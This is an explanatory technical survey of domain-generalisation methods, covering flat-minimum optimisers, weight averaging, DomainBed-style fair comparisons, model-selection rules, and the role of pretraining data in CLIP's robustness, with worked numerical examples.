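Each SAM update needs two rounds of backpropagation, so training takes roughly twice as much computation. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for twice as long. SAM still cut one network's error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 2.2% to 1.6%. But the test photographs came from the same distribution as the training photographs.

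### Averaging along one run

The weights of a network trained on small batches of examples never fully settle. If a weight moves between −0.1 and 0.1 in the narrow valley, the loss is 0.5 at each end, but the average weight is 0, where the loss is 0. Averaging can therefore find the middle of a valley even when no single training step reaches it.

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) applied weight averaging to domain generalisation. Its method, stochastic weight averaging densely, averages the weights after every update. Averaging starts when the loss on validation images stops improving and ends when that loss has clearly risen, to keep overfitted weights out of the average.

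SWAD and SAM were tested on the five image collections of DomainBed, the testing framework of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Each test held out one domain and trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the others. The validation images came only from the training domains.

| Collection | ERM | SAM | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs and artwork) | 84.2% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | 77.3% | 79.4% | 79.1% |
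| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 67.6% | 69.6% | 70.6% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.8% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| DomainNet (photographs and drawings) | 44.0% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| Average | 64.2% | 64.5% | 66.9% |

*Accuracy on unseen domains.*

SWAD beats ERM on all five collections. SAM beats ERM on four but scores 4.5 points lower on the wildlife cameras, so its average is almost the same as ERM's. Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points for SWAD because they compare it with DomainBed's published ERM score of 63.3%. The gain is 2.7 points over their own ERM run, shown here, which trained three times as long on DomainNet.

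Better performance on the training domains does not seem to explain this gain. In a separate test on PACS, CutMix, which trains on images patched together from two others, raised accuracy from 96.6% to 97.6% on new images from the training domains but lowered it from 85.3% to 83.8% on unseen domains. SWAD scored 97.7% on the training domains and 87.1% on unseen ones.

### Averaging across runs

Engineers usually train a network many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. Model soups, introduced by Wortsman and colleagues in 2022, average the weights of these networks instead. The simplest method averages all of them. A "greedy" method goes through the networks from best to worst on validation data and adds each one only if doing so does not reduce the averaged network's accuracy on that data.

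Averaging could easily fail. In the example above, the average of the two valley bottoms is $w=2.5$, where the loss is 3.2. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) avoid such failures by starting every run from the same pretrained weights and varying the settings only mildly. With extreme settings or different starting points for the last layer, the average could be worse than the individual networks.

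The DiWA method uses essentially the same recipes as model soups. It was tested on DomainBed with a ResNet-50, again with settings chosen on the training domains. In the version below, each run began with a last layer already fitted to the pretrained features.

| What they used | Average accuracy | Networks to run for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network (ERM) | 65.6% | 1 |
| Weights averaged along one run | 67.1% | 1 |
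| Predictions of 20 networks, averaged | 67.2% | 20 |
| Weights of 20 networks, averaged | 67.6% | 1 |
| Weights of 60 networks, averaged | 68.0% | 1 |

Averaging weights along a single training run gains 1.5 points, and DiWA gains 2.4 with 60 networks, so the extra runs add less than a point. But an engineer who has already trained 20 networks to choose the settings can average them with almost no extra compute.

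### Is flatness the reason?

Cha and colleagues justify SWAD with an upper limit on the loss in a new domain $T$, given $I$ training domains $D_i$. Leaving out a term that depends on the amount of data, it is

$$R_T(\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta)\;+\;\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)$$

A flat minimum lowers the first term. The divergence in the second term is like the distance in the limit for DANN, but it compares inputs rather than features, so it is the same for every network. If the divergence reaches its maximum of 2 for every training domain, the second term equals 1, the largest loss the theorem allows, so the limit guarantees nothing, however flat the minimum is. The theorem also assumes that the correct label for each input is the same in every domain, which rules out concept shift.

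Measuring flatness also has an older problem. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling the weights of many networks can make them arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the sharpness but not the output.

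For example, a network with two weights might compute $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$. The correct output for $x=1$ is 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Weights ($w_1$, $w_2$) | Loss | Loss after adding 0.1 to $w_2$ | Loss after raising $w_2$ by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10, 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well, but one looks far sharper when the change to the weights has a fixed size. Changing each weight in proportion to its size, as in the last column, removes this difference. Researchers call this measure adaptive sharpness.

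But adaptive sharpness is a poor predictor too. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured it for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings. They compared the networks in pairs and counted how often the sharper one had the higher error. The resulting rank correlation was close to zero or negative on ImageNet and several shifted versions of it. In several experiments, including some with fine-tuned networks, the sharper networks consistently did better on shifted data. Sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and these settings can help or hurt generalisation depending on the task.

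SAM could still be useful despite these correlations, because an optimiser can help for reasons other than the quantity it minimises. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) gives an example in two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, some maximally flat networks fail to generalise, but algorithms that minimise sharpness still find networks that generalise.

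### Averaging as a way to reduce variance

Ramé and colleagues offer another explanation. When several networks have similar weights, averaging the weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging their outputs. This makes weight averaging a cheap form of ensembling, in which the individual errors of many networks partly cancel. For squared error and $M$ networks, the expected error on a new domain is approximately

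$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible runs. Variance measures how much one run differs from that average, and covariance measures how much different runs deviate from it in the same way. The approximation also adds an error that grows as the weights move apart.

Suppose the squared bias is 0.04, the variance 0.06 and the covariance 0.02. One network has an expected error of 0.10, and averaging 20 networks reduces it to $0.04+0.003+0.019=0.062$. If all 20 networks made identical predictions, the covariance would equal the variance and averaging would not reduce the error.

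Networks that agree on familiar data can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, as the fifty copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated photographs. Covariate shift therefore raises variance, which averaging reduces, so averaging should help. Under concept shift the main problem is bias, which averaging doesn't remove. Every network trained on Colored MNIST learns to rely on colour, so their average does too, and Ramé and colleagues confirmed that weight averaging fails on that dataset.

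They also compared the two explanations on the artwork in OfficeHome. SAM found minima about as flat as weight averaging did, but was less accurate. Combining SAM with averaging gave flatter minima still, but was no more accurate than averaging alone. Averaging 20 runs gave 67.3% accuracy with ordinary training and 66.7% with SAM. Networks saved along a SAM run made errors that were more alike, so averaging cancelled less of the error.

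Cha and colleagues, using a different measure on PACS, had found that SWAD's minima were flatter than SAM's, so their results alone could fit either the flatness or the variance explanation. Stronger evidence for variance is that averaging the predictions of 20 networks works almost as well as averaging their weights, although it does not move any network to a flatter minimum.

### Staying close to the pretrained weights

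Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) include weight averaging in *ERM++*, an improved version of ordinary training. They note that an average taken from early in a run also pulls the network back towards its pretrained weights.

WiSE-FT, another method by Wortsman and colleagues, does this deliberately. It fine-tunes a pretrained network and then interpolates between the weights before and after:

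$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If a weight was 2.0 before fine-tuning and 3.0 after, averaging the two with $\alpha=0.5$ gives 2.5. The aim is to learn the new task without losing the broader abilities from pretraining.

At each training step, Mixout replaces a random selection of the current weights with their pretrained values and updates only the others. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) found in *High-Rate Mixout* that it works best on unseen domains when it replaces 80% of the weights in a ResNet-50 or 90% in a small vision transformer. With 90% replaced, the weight in the example above would average 2.1, the same as WiSE-FT with $\alpha=0.1$. Because the selection keeps changing, Mixout also trains many overlapping networks at once, much like an ensemble. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 28% of images from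 the training domains and 43% from an unseen one.

Mixout has to keep changing which weights it resets to their pretrained values. On OfficeHome, a ResNet-50 scored 72.1% with high-rate Mixout but only 67.3% when one fixed set of weights stayed frozen throughout. Training with a fixed set was also unstable unless the frozen share was cut to 10%.

| Method | Training cost | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
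|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| High-rate Mixout | About 0.7 | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| DiWA, 18 networks | 18 | 69.0% | 67.1% |
| Predictions of 18 networks, averaged | 18 | 68.8% | 67.0% |

*Average accuracy on unseen domains in DomainBed, with settings chosen on the training domains. One ordinary run has a training cost of 1.*

Mixout matches DiWA on the ResNet-50 but not on the transformer. Its gain over ERM on the ResNet-50 comes almost entirely from the wildlife cameras, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.4%. Across the other four collections it averages only 0.2 points more, and it scores slightly lower than ERM on VLCS and DomainNet.

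Skipping the gradients for weights that need no update reduces computation. A training step includes a forward pass, gradients for the weights and gradients for each layer's inputs, and each takes about a third of the work. Skipping 80% of the weight gradients therefore reduces computation by about 27%. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues calculated this figure rather than timing the training, so the reduction on real hardware may differ.

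The 18-fold compute figure for DiWA counts the networks trained during its search for good settings, but the table leaves out Mixout's search, so the two methods' figures are not directly comparable. Mixout's advantage is largest when engineers already know which settings to use and have only enough compute for one run. If they have to search anyway, DiWA can reuse the networks they would otherwise discard.

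## Do these methods beat ordinary training in fair comparisons?

When every method gets the same network, data and tuning, changing the training objective seldom improves much on ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), although there are exceptions with video and machine-sensor data. Weight averaging, better starting weights and changes to the network itself have produced larger gains. Most benchmarks contain few shifts in which a cue that was useful in training becomes misleading, so they are a poor test of methods designed for that problem.

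### The DomainBed study

In 2020, papers on domain generalisation differed in their networks, data splits and ways of choosing settings, so nobody could tell how much of a reported gain came from the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to remove these differences. The 2021 version of their study compared fourteen algorithms, including ERM, on seven image datasets, which required training 58,000 models.

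Five of the collections are those on which Cha and colleagues later tested SWAD. The others are Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, whose domains are digits turned by different angles. Every algorithm went through the same procedure:

1. Hold out one domain for the test.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of a penalty, and train a network with each.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
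4. Do the same for every other domain, then repeat the whole study twice with new random choices.

All the networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, except those used on the digits. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven collections for ERM and seven methods from the earlier sections, under each of three rules for choosing the network.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
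|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| MLDG | 66.7% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| ARM | 66.1% | 62.2% | 68.1% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point. This is true of the first and last columns, where CORAL leads by 0.9 and 0.5 points, but not of the middle column, where it leads by 1.8. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM anywhere, though with three repetitions they could easily have missed a real gain of one point.

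IRM, V-REx and Group DRO have low averages mainly because of DomainNet, the largest collection, where they scored between 33% and 34%, compared with 40.9% for ERM. Averaged over the other six collections, all three scored within 0.8 points of ERM.

The study also shows how much an uncontrolled comparison can mislead. Representation self-challenging (RSC), which suppresses the most predictive features during training, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but scored 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below ERM's 85.5%. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 made more difference than any algorithm, raising ERM's average on the five non-digit collections from 58.0% to 63.3%.

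Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that many of the algorithms turn into ERM, or something close to it, at certain settings, for example when the weight of a penalty is zero. If the penalty does harm, tuning can switch it off, so a method that matches ERM may have contributed nothing. They also stress that a negative result holds only for the setting in which they obtained it.

### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

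In ordinary machine learning, engineers choose settings on held-back data that resemble the test data. In domain generalisation they have no such data, so the choice itself requires an assumption about the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm without a rule for this choice as incomplete. Their three rules are:

- Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the training domains. It suits a new domain that resembles them.
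- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several networks with the same settings, leaving out a different training domain each time and testing on it. The settings with the best average win, and engineers use them to retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains come from a common population.
- Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on examples from the test domain. It is not a valid way to compare methods for domain generalisation, because in real use nobody has those labels. To limit the advantage, DomainBed allows one look per combination of settings, at the end of training.

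Suppose IRM produces a network that uses colour when its penalty is weak and one that uses shape when its penalty is strong. On Colored MNIST, with the reversed domain as the test, the rules would score them as follows.

| Selection rule | Score of the colour network | Score of the shape network | Network chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 85% | 75% | Colour |
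| Oracle | 10% | 75% | Shape |

Both valid rules reject the network that would do well. Leave-one-domain-out has a further problem here, because holding out one of the two training domains leaves IRM with no second domain to compare it with.

The DomainBed results fit this reasoning. Each score below is an average of three cases, each tested on a different domain, so the scores are not comparable with those in the original IRM experiment.

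| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| V-REx | 51.8% | 36.9% | 67.0% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |

*Accuracy on Colored MNIST in DomainBed.*

IRM leads ERM by half a point under the first rule and by ten points under the oracle. Its lead of 3.6 points in the middle column is smaller than the standard error of its score, 4.2 points. So the penalty can make a network rely on shape, but an engineer judging by accuracy on the training domains would have no reason to keep that network.

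Model selection affects ERM's results too. On TerraIncognita's wildlife camera images, ERM scored 46.1% with training-domain validation and 53.0% with oracle selection.

### A stronger version of ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their image collections were realistic, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggested using medical scans from different hospitals instead. WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes shifts of this sort, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites WILDS as another benchmark on which ERM has proved hard to beat, so the result is not limited to cartoons and sketches.

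Weight averaging later beat ERM on DomainBed, and Teterwak and colleagues took this further with ERM++, which keeps the ordinary average loss but improves the rest of the training procedure. ERM++ trains until accuracy on validation images stops improving, then retrains on all the images, including those used for validation. It also starts from better pretrained weights, trains the new last layer before changing the others, and averages the weights during training.

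On the five non-digit collections, ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 64.2% for ERM and 68.1% for the best earlier combination of methods. Adding other methods to ERM++ helped much less than adding them to ERM. One of these methods, MIRO, keeps a network's features informative about those of the pretrained network.

| Added method | Built on ERM | Built on ERM++ |
|---|---|---|
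| None | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| MIRO | 65.9% | 69.4% |
| DiWA | 68.0% | 69.3% |

DiWA's gain shrinks from 3.8 points over the old ERM to 0.4 over ERM++, presumably because ERM++ already averages weights. A new method's reported gain of four points over the old ERM could therefore come from something that careful ordinary training already does.

ERM++ has a narrower lead over other methods than its headline result suggests. It scored 67.6% with the older starting weights and 67.7% without retraining on the validation images, both slightly below the best earlier result. Teterwak and colleagues argue that the retraining is fair because every method uses the validation images in some way, but the other methods could also be retrained on them.

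Weight averaging seems to be the most important ingredient. Without it, the reported average falls to 65.9%. However, the five scores given for that run average 63.9%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

### Phones, kitchens and motors

Most of this evidence comes from photographs and drawings. Two large studies from 2026 asked whether the same holds for other data.

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, trained networks to tell from a phone's motion sensors whether its owner was sitting, standing, walking, running or using stairs. The unseen domain was a different dataset in one series of tests and a different position on the body, such as the shin instead of the waist, in the other. They combined thirteen training objectives with five ways of setting the starting weights and four versions of each of four types of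 network, which took 410,400 runs. They chose settings using only the training domains.

No objective on its own significantly beat ordinary training (ERM) in either series, and several were significantly worse across datasets. ERM++ had the largest average gain, 0.8 points, which was not significant. Over all the settings Napoli and Borin tried, ERM++ beat ERM in 53% of runs, CORAL in 41%, Group DRO in 40% and V-REx in 34%.

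Dynamic domain generalisation (DDG), which modifies the network to build new filters for each input from a set of learned templates, gave the clearest gain of any single change. It raised accuracy across datasets by a significant 1.4 points. The best combination, DDG with ERM++, raised it by 2.9 points. Across body positions, DDG, ERM++ and a self-supervised first stage of training together raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

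These combined gains are probably overstated, because Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by accuracy on the test domains, so the top results are partly luck. But all ten of the best combinations across datasets included DDG, which would be unlikely if DDG had no effect. The gains also depended heavily on the network. DDG alone raised a transformer's accuracy across datasets by 5.7 points and lowered a ResNet's by 1.2.

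The gap between valid selection and oracle selection was large here too. For the best combinations of all three kinds of change, checkpoints chosen using the training domains gained an average of 2.3 points across datasets and 2.0 across body positions, while the best checkpoints from the same runs gained 4.3 and 7.6. Unlike DomainBed's oracle, this one could choose among 100 checkpoints per run, so its gains are partly luck. Even so, a better selection rule might improve results more than a new objective would.

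The other study, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared ERM with eight specialised methods on networks that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. It trained 7,402 networks. It tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, again chose between them using only the training domains, and ran the chosen settings with three random seeds.

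| Task and unseen domain | ERM | Best specialised method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in videos, another language or collection | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 1.0 |
| Actions, performed by humans, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 2.0 |
| Actions, in another kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 5.1 |
| Motor faults, under other operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 8.3 |

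*Accuracy after training on several domains. The two action tasks use video and sound.*

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which fits the first two rows. On the humans, animals and cartoons, the gain of 2.0 points is less than twice its standard error, which is about 1.2 points based on the reported variation between seeds. But the gains of five points in kitchens and eight on motors are too large to call marginal.

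It is unclear whether anyone could have picked the right method in advance. MBCD was the best in kitchens and the worst on motors, where it scored below ERM. MOOSA, which adds tasks that need no labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made of features from different inputs, is a stronger candidate. It beat ERM in all ten of the study's comparisons with several training domains, by 3.5 points on average, although many of these comparisons share the same data. But when Dong and colleagues replaced the video and sound networks with transformers, MOOSA fell about one point below ERM on both action tasks. Its advantage seems to depend on the network, and they did not repeat the motor experiment with a different one.

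### What a small difference can mean

Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, tested a method that divides a network's features by a learned number for each training domain, an idea loosely inspired by curved geometry. They ran six versions of the training on four of DomainBed's collections, holding out each collection's four domains in turn and using four random seeds, for a total of 384 runs.

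The full method scored lower than ERM on all four collections, by 0.8 to 3.0 points and by 1.6 on average. The difference was not statistically significant, but this test cannot reach significance with only four collections. It measures how likely a pattern of wins and losses at least this extreme would be if each method were equally likely to win on each collection. Four collections allow $2^4=16$ patterns. The observed pattern and its reverse are the two most extreme, so the smallest possible $p$-value is $2/16=0.125$. Getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least six collections, since $2/2^6\approx0.03$.

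One control ran the new method's training code with every added loss term switched off and the scaling fixed. Like the full method, it scored about 1.7 points below ERM, so the method's idea may have had almost no effect. The code differed from ordinary ERM in incidental ways, such as how often it updated the running averages used to normalise features. Such differences can evidently change scores by as much as the gains many papers report.

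Gupta and Sethi also found that one intended loss term was always zero because of a programming error. Their result therefore applies to the method as it ran, without that term, and they do not claim to have tested curved representations in general.

Researchers continue to report improvements from new methods. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy than strong baselines on DomainBed's collections in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. They argue that a feature shared by only some of the training domains can still be useful. Their network, MESSI, contains several small subnetworks called experts, and a router sets how much each one contributes to a prediction. Training aligns an expert's features only across the domains that rely on that expert.

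They support this with a proof that requiring exact invariance across more domains can never increase, and may reduce, the information the features carry about the label. The proof is sound, because each new domain adds a constraint, but losing information about the training labels may help on new domains. On Colored MNIST, for example, discarding colour loses such information but greatly improves accuracy on the reversed domain. The router also has to choose experts for inputs from a domain it has never seen, and a wrong choice could reintroduce an unreliable cue.

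The reported gains would support the idea of partial invariance only if the comparison included the same experts and router trained with ERM, from the same starting weights and with equal tuning. The ERM control matters because Napoli and Borin found that a change to the network helped under ordinary ERM, with no invariance objective. Equal tuning also matters because MESSI has four extra loss terms with weights to set, which give it more opportunities for tuning than ERM has.

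### Can the benchmarks detect success?

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) compared many networks' accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on shifted data. On many benchmarks, the two rose together roughly linearly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly suggested that a pretrained network's original accuracy on ImageNet largely determines how well it generalises in DomainBed. But Teterwak and colleagues found that starting weights with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet led to 62.3% accuracy on unseen domains, while weights with 76.1% led to 66.6%.

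Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that a benchmark is a poor test of robustness to spurious correlations if networks with higher training accuracy also have higher test accuracy. If a cue helps in training but hurts in the test, networks that rely on it more should do better in training and worse in the test. Test accuracy should then fall as training accuracy rises, or at least not rise strongly.

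In Colored MNIST, for example, suppose a network classifies a randomly chosen fraction $s$ of the images by colour and the rest by shape. Colour gives the right label for 85% of the training images and shape for 75%, so the network's training accuracy is $75+10s$ per cent. Its test accuracy depends on how reliable colour is in the new domain.

| Colour is right in the test | Test accuracy | As the network relies more on colour |
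|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | $75+5s$ | Training and test accuracy both rise |
| 75% of the time | $75$ | Training accuracy rises, test accuracy stays the same |
| 10% of the time | $75-65s$ | Training accuracy rises, test accuracy falls |

In the first row, colour is less reliable at test time than in training, but the network that relies entirely on colour still scores highest. An invariance penalty that worked perfectly would lower test accuracy by five points, so a researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the penalty had failed. The penalty can improve accuracy on this benchmark only if colour predicts the label correctly less than 75% of the time, which is the accuracy of shape.

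This helps explain why results differ so much between benchmarks. On Waterbirds, researchers measure accuracy on the groups where the background is misleading, and Group DRO beats ERM by a wide margin. In DomainBed, where the groups are the training domains and the score is the average accuracy over a whole new domain, Group DRO has no advantage.

An engineer who expects shifts like those between DomainBed's image collections still has good reason to start with ERM. But the ties with ERM do not show how an invariance penalty would perform if an important cue reversed. A rising line also does not prove that networks ignore spurious cues, because differences in general quality between networks could hide a smaller harmful effect.

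Good performance on a standard benchmark may not carry over when the test changes in other ways. When Dong and colleagues blurred the video in the test on humans, animals and cartoon figures, every method lost between 8 and 13 points, and one fell from second place to seventh.

### When ordinary training should lose

Zhu and colleagues describe a severe form of concept shift under which ERM is provably suboptimal. In this situation, which they call posterior drift, the best label for the same input changes substantially between domains. This often happens with language, because people disagree about whether a given sentence is offensive.

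Suppose two equally large groups of readers judge a sentence, and 90% of group A and 20% of group B find it offensive. Overall, 55% do, so the best single answer is "offensive", which is wrong for 10% of group A and 80% of group B, or 45% of all readers. A classifier that knows each reader's group can answer "offensive" for A and "not offensive" for B, which is wrong for 10% of A and 20% of B, or 15% of all readers.

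Zhu and colleagues call such information about the domain metadata. Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ be the lowest possible error rate of a classifier that sees only the input, and $R_{\text{DI}}$ the lowest possible for one that also sees the metadata. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{disagree}}\big]\;\le\;R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\;\le\;P(\text{disagree})$$

The two best classifiers "disagree" when they give different answers. The margin $\gamma$ is the difference in probability between the two most likely labels once the metadata are known. In the example, the classifiers disagree only for group B, which is half the readers, and the margin there is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. The lower limit is $0.5\times0.6=0.3$, which equals the 30-point gain, and the upper limit is 0.5.

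If the two classifiers never disagree, metadata don't help. This is roughly true of PACS, where a dog is labelled "dog" in every drawing style, and Zhu and colleagues suggest this is why ERM is so hard to beat there.

Zhu and colleagues assume that new domains come from the same population as the training domains. Under that assumption, an invariance penalty such as IRM's can't improve on ERM's average error when data is unlimited. Both methods train classifiers that use only the input, and ERM is designed to find the one with the lowest average error over the pooled population. IRM could still do better in the worst domain, or in a domain from outside the population, such as one where colour reverses.

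Using metadata requires enough training domains to learn how the metadata relate to the labels. Unlabelled inputs from the new domain can serve the same purpose. ARM, which adapts to a batch of such inputs, was the only method in DomainBed clearly ahead of ERM on Colored MNIST under training-domain validation, with 56.2% against 51.5%. In that dataset, shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% of images when colour is right 90% of the time, but in only 30% when colour is right 10% of the time. A network could therefore work out from a batch of unlabelled images whether to trust colour, although nobody has shown that ARM gained its advantage this way.

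Medical data give some support to the idea that the type of shift decides whether specialised methods beat ordinary training (ERM). In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared eight methods on medical images and patient records from several hospitals. No method consistently beat ERM on the real images. When they added artificial but plausible shifts and biases to the data, specialised methods beat ERM in some cases involving measurements of patients over time, though the gains were limited.

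## How much of the robustness comes from the pretraining data?

In fair comparisons, better starting weights have often helped more than a new objective. Those weights come from pretraining, so the pretraining data may explain some of the improvement. CLIP is an image model known for its robustness, and experiments suggest that this robustness comes mainly from its data. Much of CLIP's success with drawings comes from drawings in its training set, although varied training images also help somewhat with styles the set did not include.

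### Learning from captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. In training, every image in a batch of $N$ pairs is compared with every text, using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine for image $i$ and text $j$, multiplied by a learned scale factor, the loss is

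$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when an image matches its own text better than the other texts, and the second is small when a text matches its own image better than the other images. Batches contained 32,768 pairs, so the first term compared each image with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones.

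To classify a picture, an engineer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text has the highest cosine with the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. A scale factor magnifies small differences in cosine. With a factor of 100, the largest that Radford and colleagues allowed, cosines of 0.28 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" give odds of $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the dog.

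CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Its accuracy also fell much less under distribution shift. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on this set, while CLIP lost 6.

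### Effective robustness

Since accuracy on shifted data usually rises with accuracy on ordinary data, researchers fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard network's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary test data. Effective robustness is the accuracy above that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

If standard networks with 75% accuracy on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNetV2, and CLIP scores 75% and 69%, CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points.

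Further training can reduce this advantage. When Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP to ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points but average robustness fell slightly. WiSE-FT is designed to avoid this trade-off by interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

### Data, captions or loss?

CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in several ways. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

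Earlier work had already found that training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same, so the number of images is unlikely to be the cause.

To test whether the captions made CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these images and texts with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, the two networks followed the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as the original CLIP. Starting from CLIP's pretrained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

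Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from a setting in which CLIP's method did produce robustness. They took a network pretrained on only the images from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs, and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted test sets |
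|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second network had no language model, but it was nearly as accurate as CLIP and had similar effective robustness. Changing the prompts did not explain CLIP's robustness, and networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of training images is the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly by making varied images easy to collect.

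Researchers disagree about whether the captions matter. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on similar mixtures of photographs and artwork, and CLIP was consistently more robust. They suggest that rich captions may be responsible. Some of their captions also named the style of the picture, which a class label does not.

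### Taking the drawings out

CLIP's training set might include copies of the test images. Radford and colleagues searched for near-duplicates in 35 test collections and found a median overlap of 2.2%. They estimated that the overlap raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any collection.

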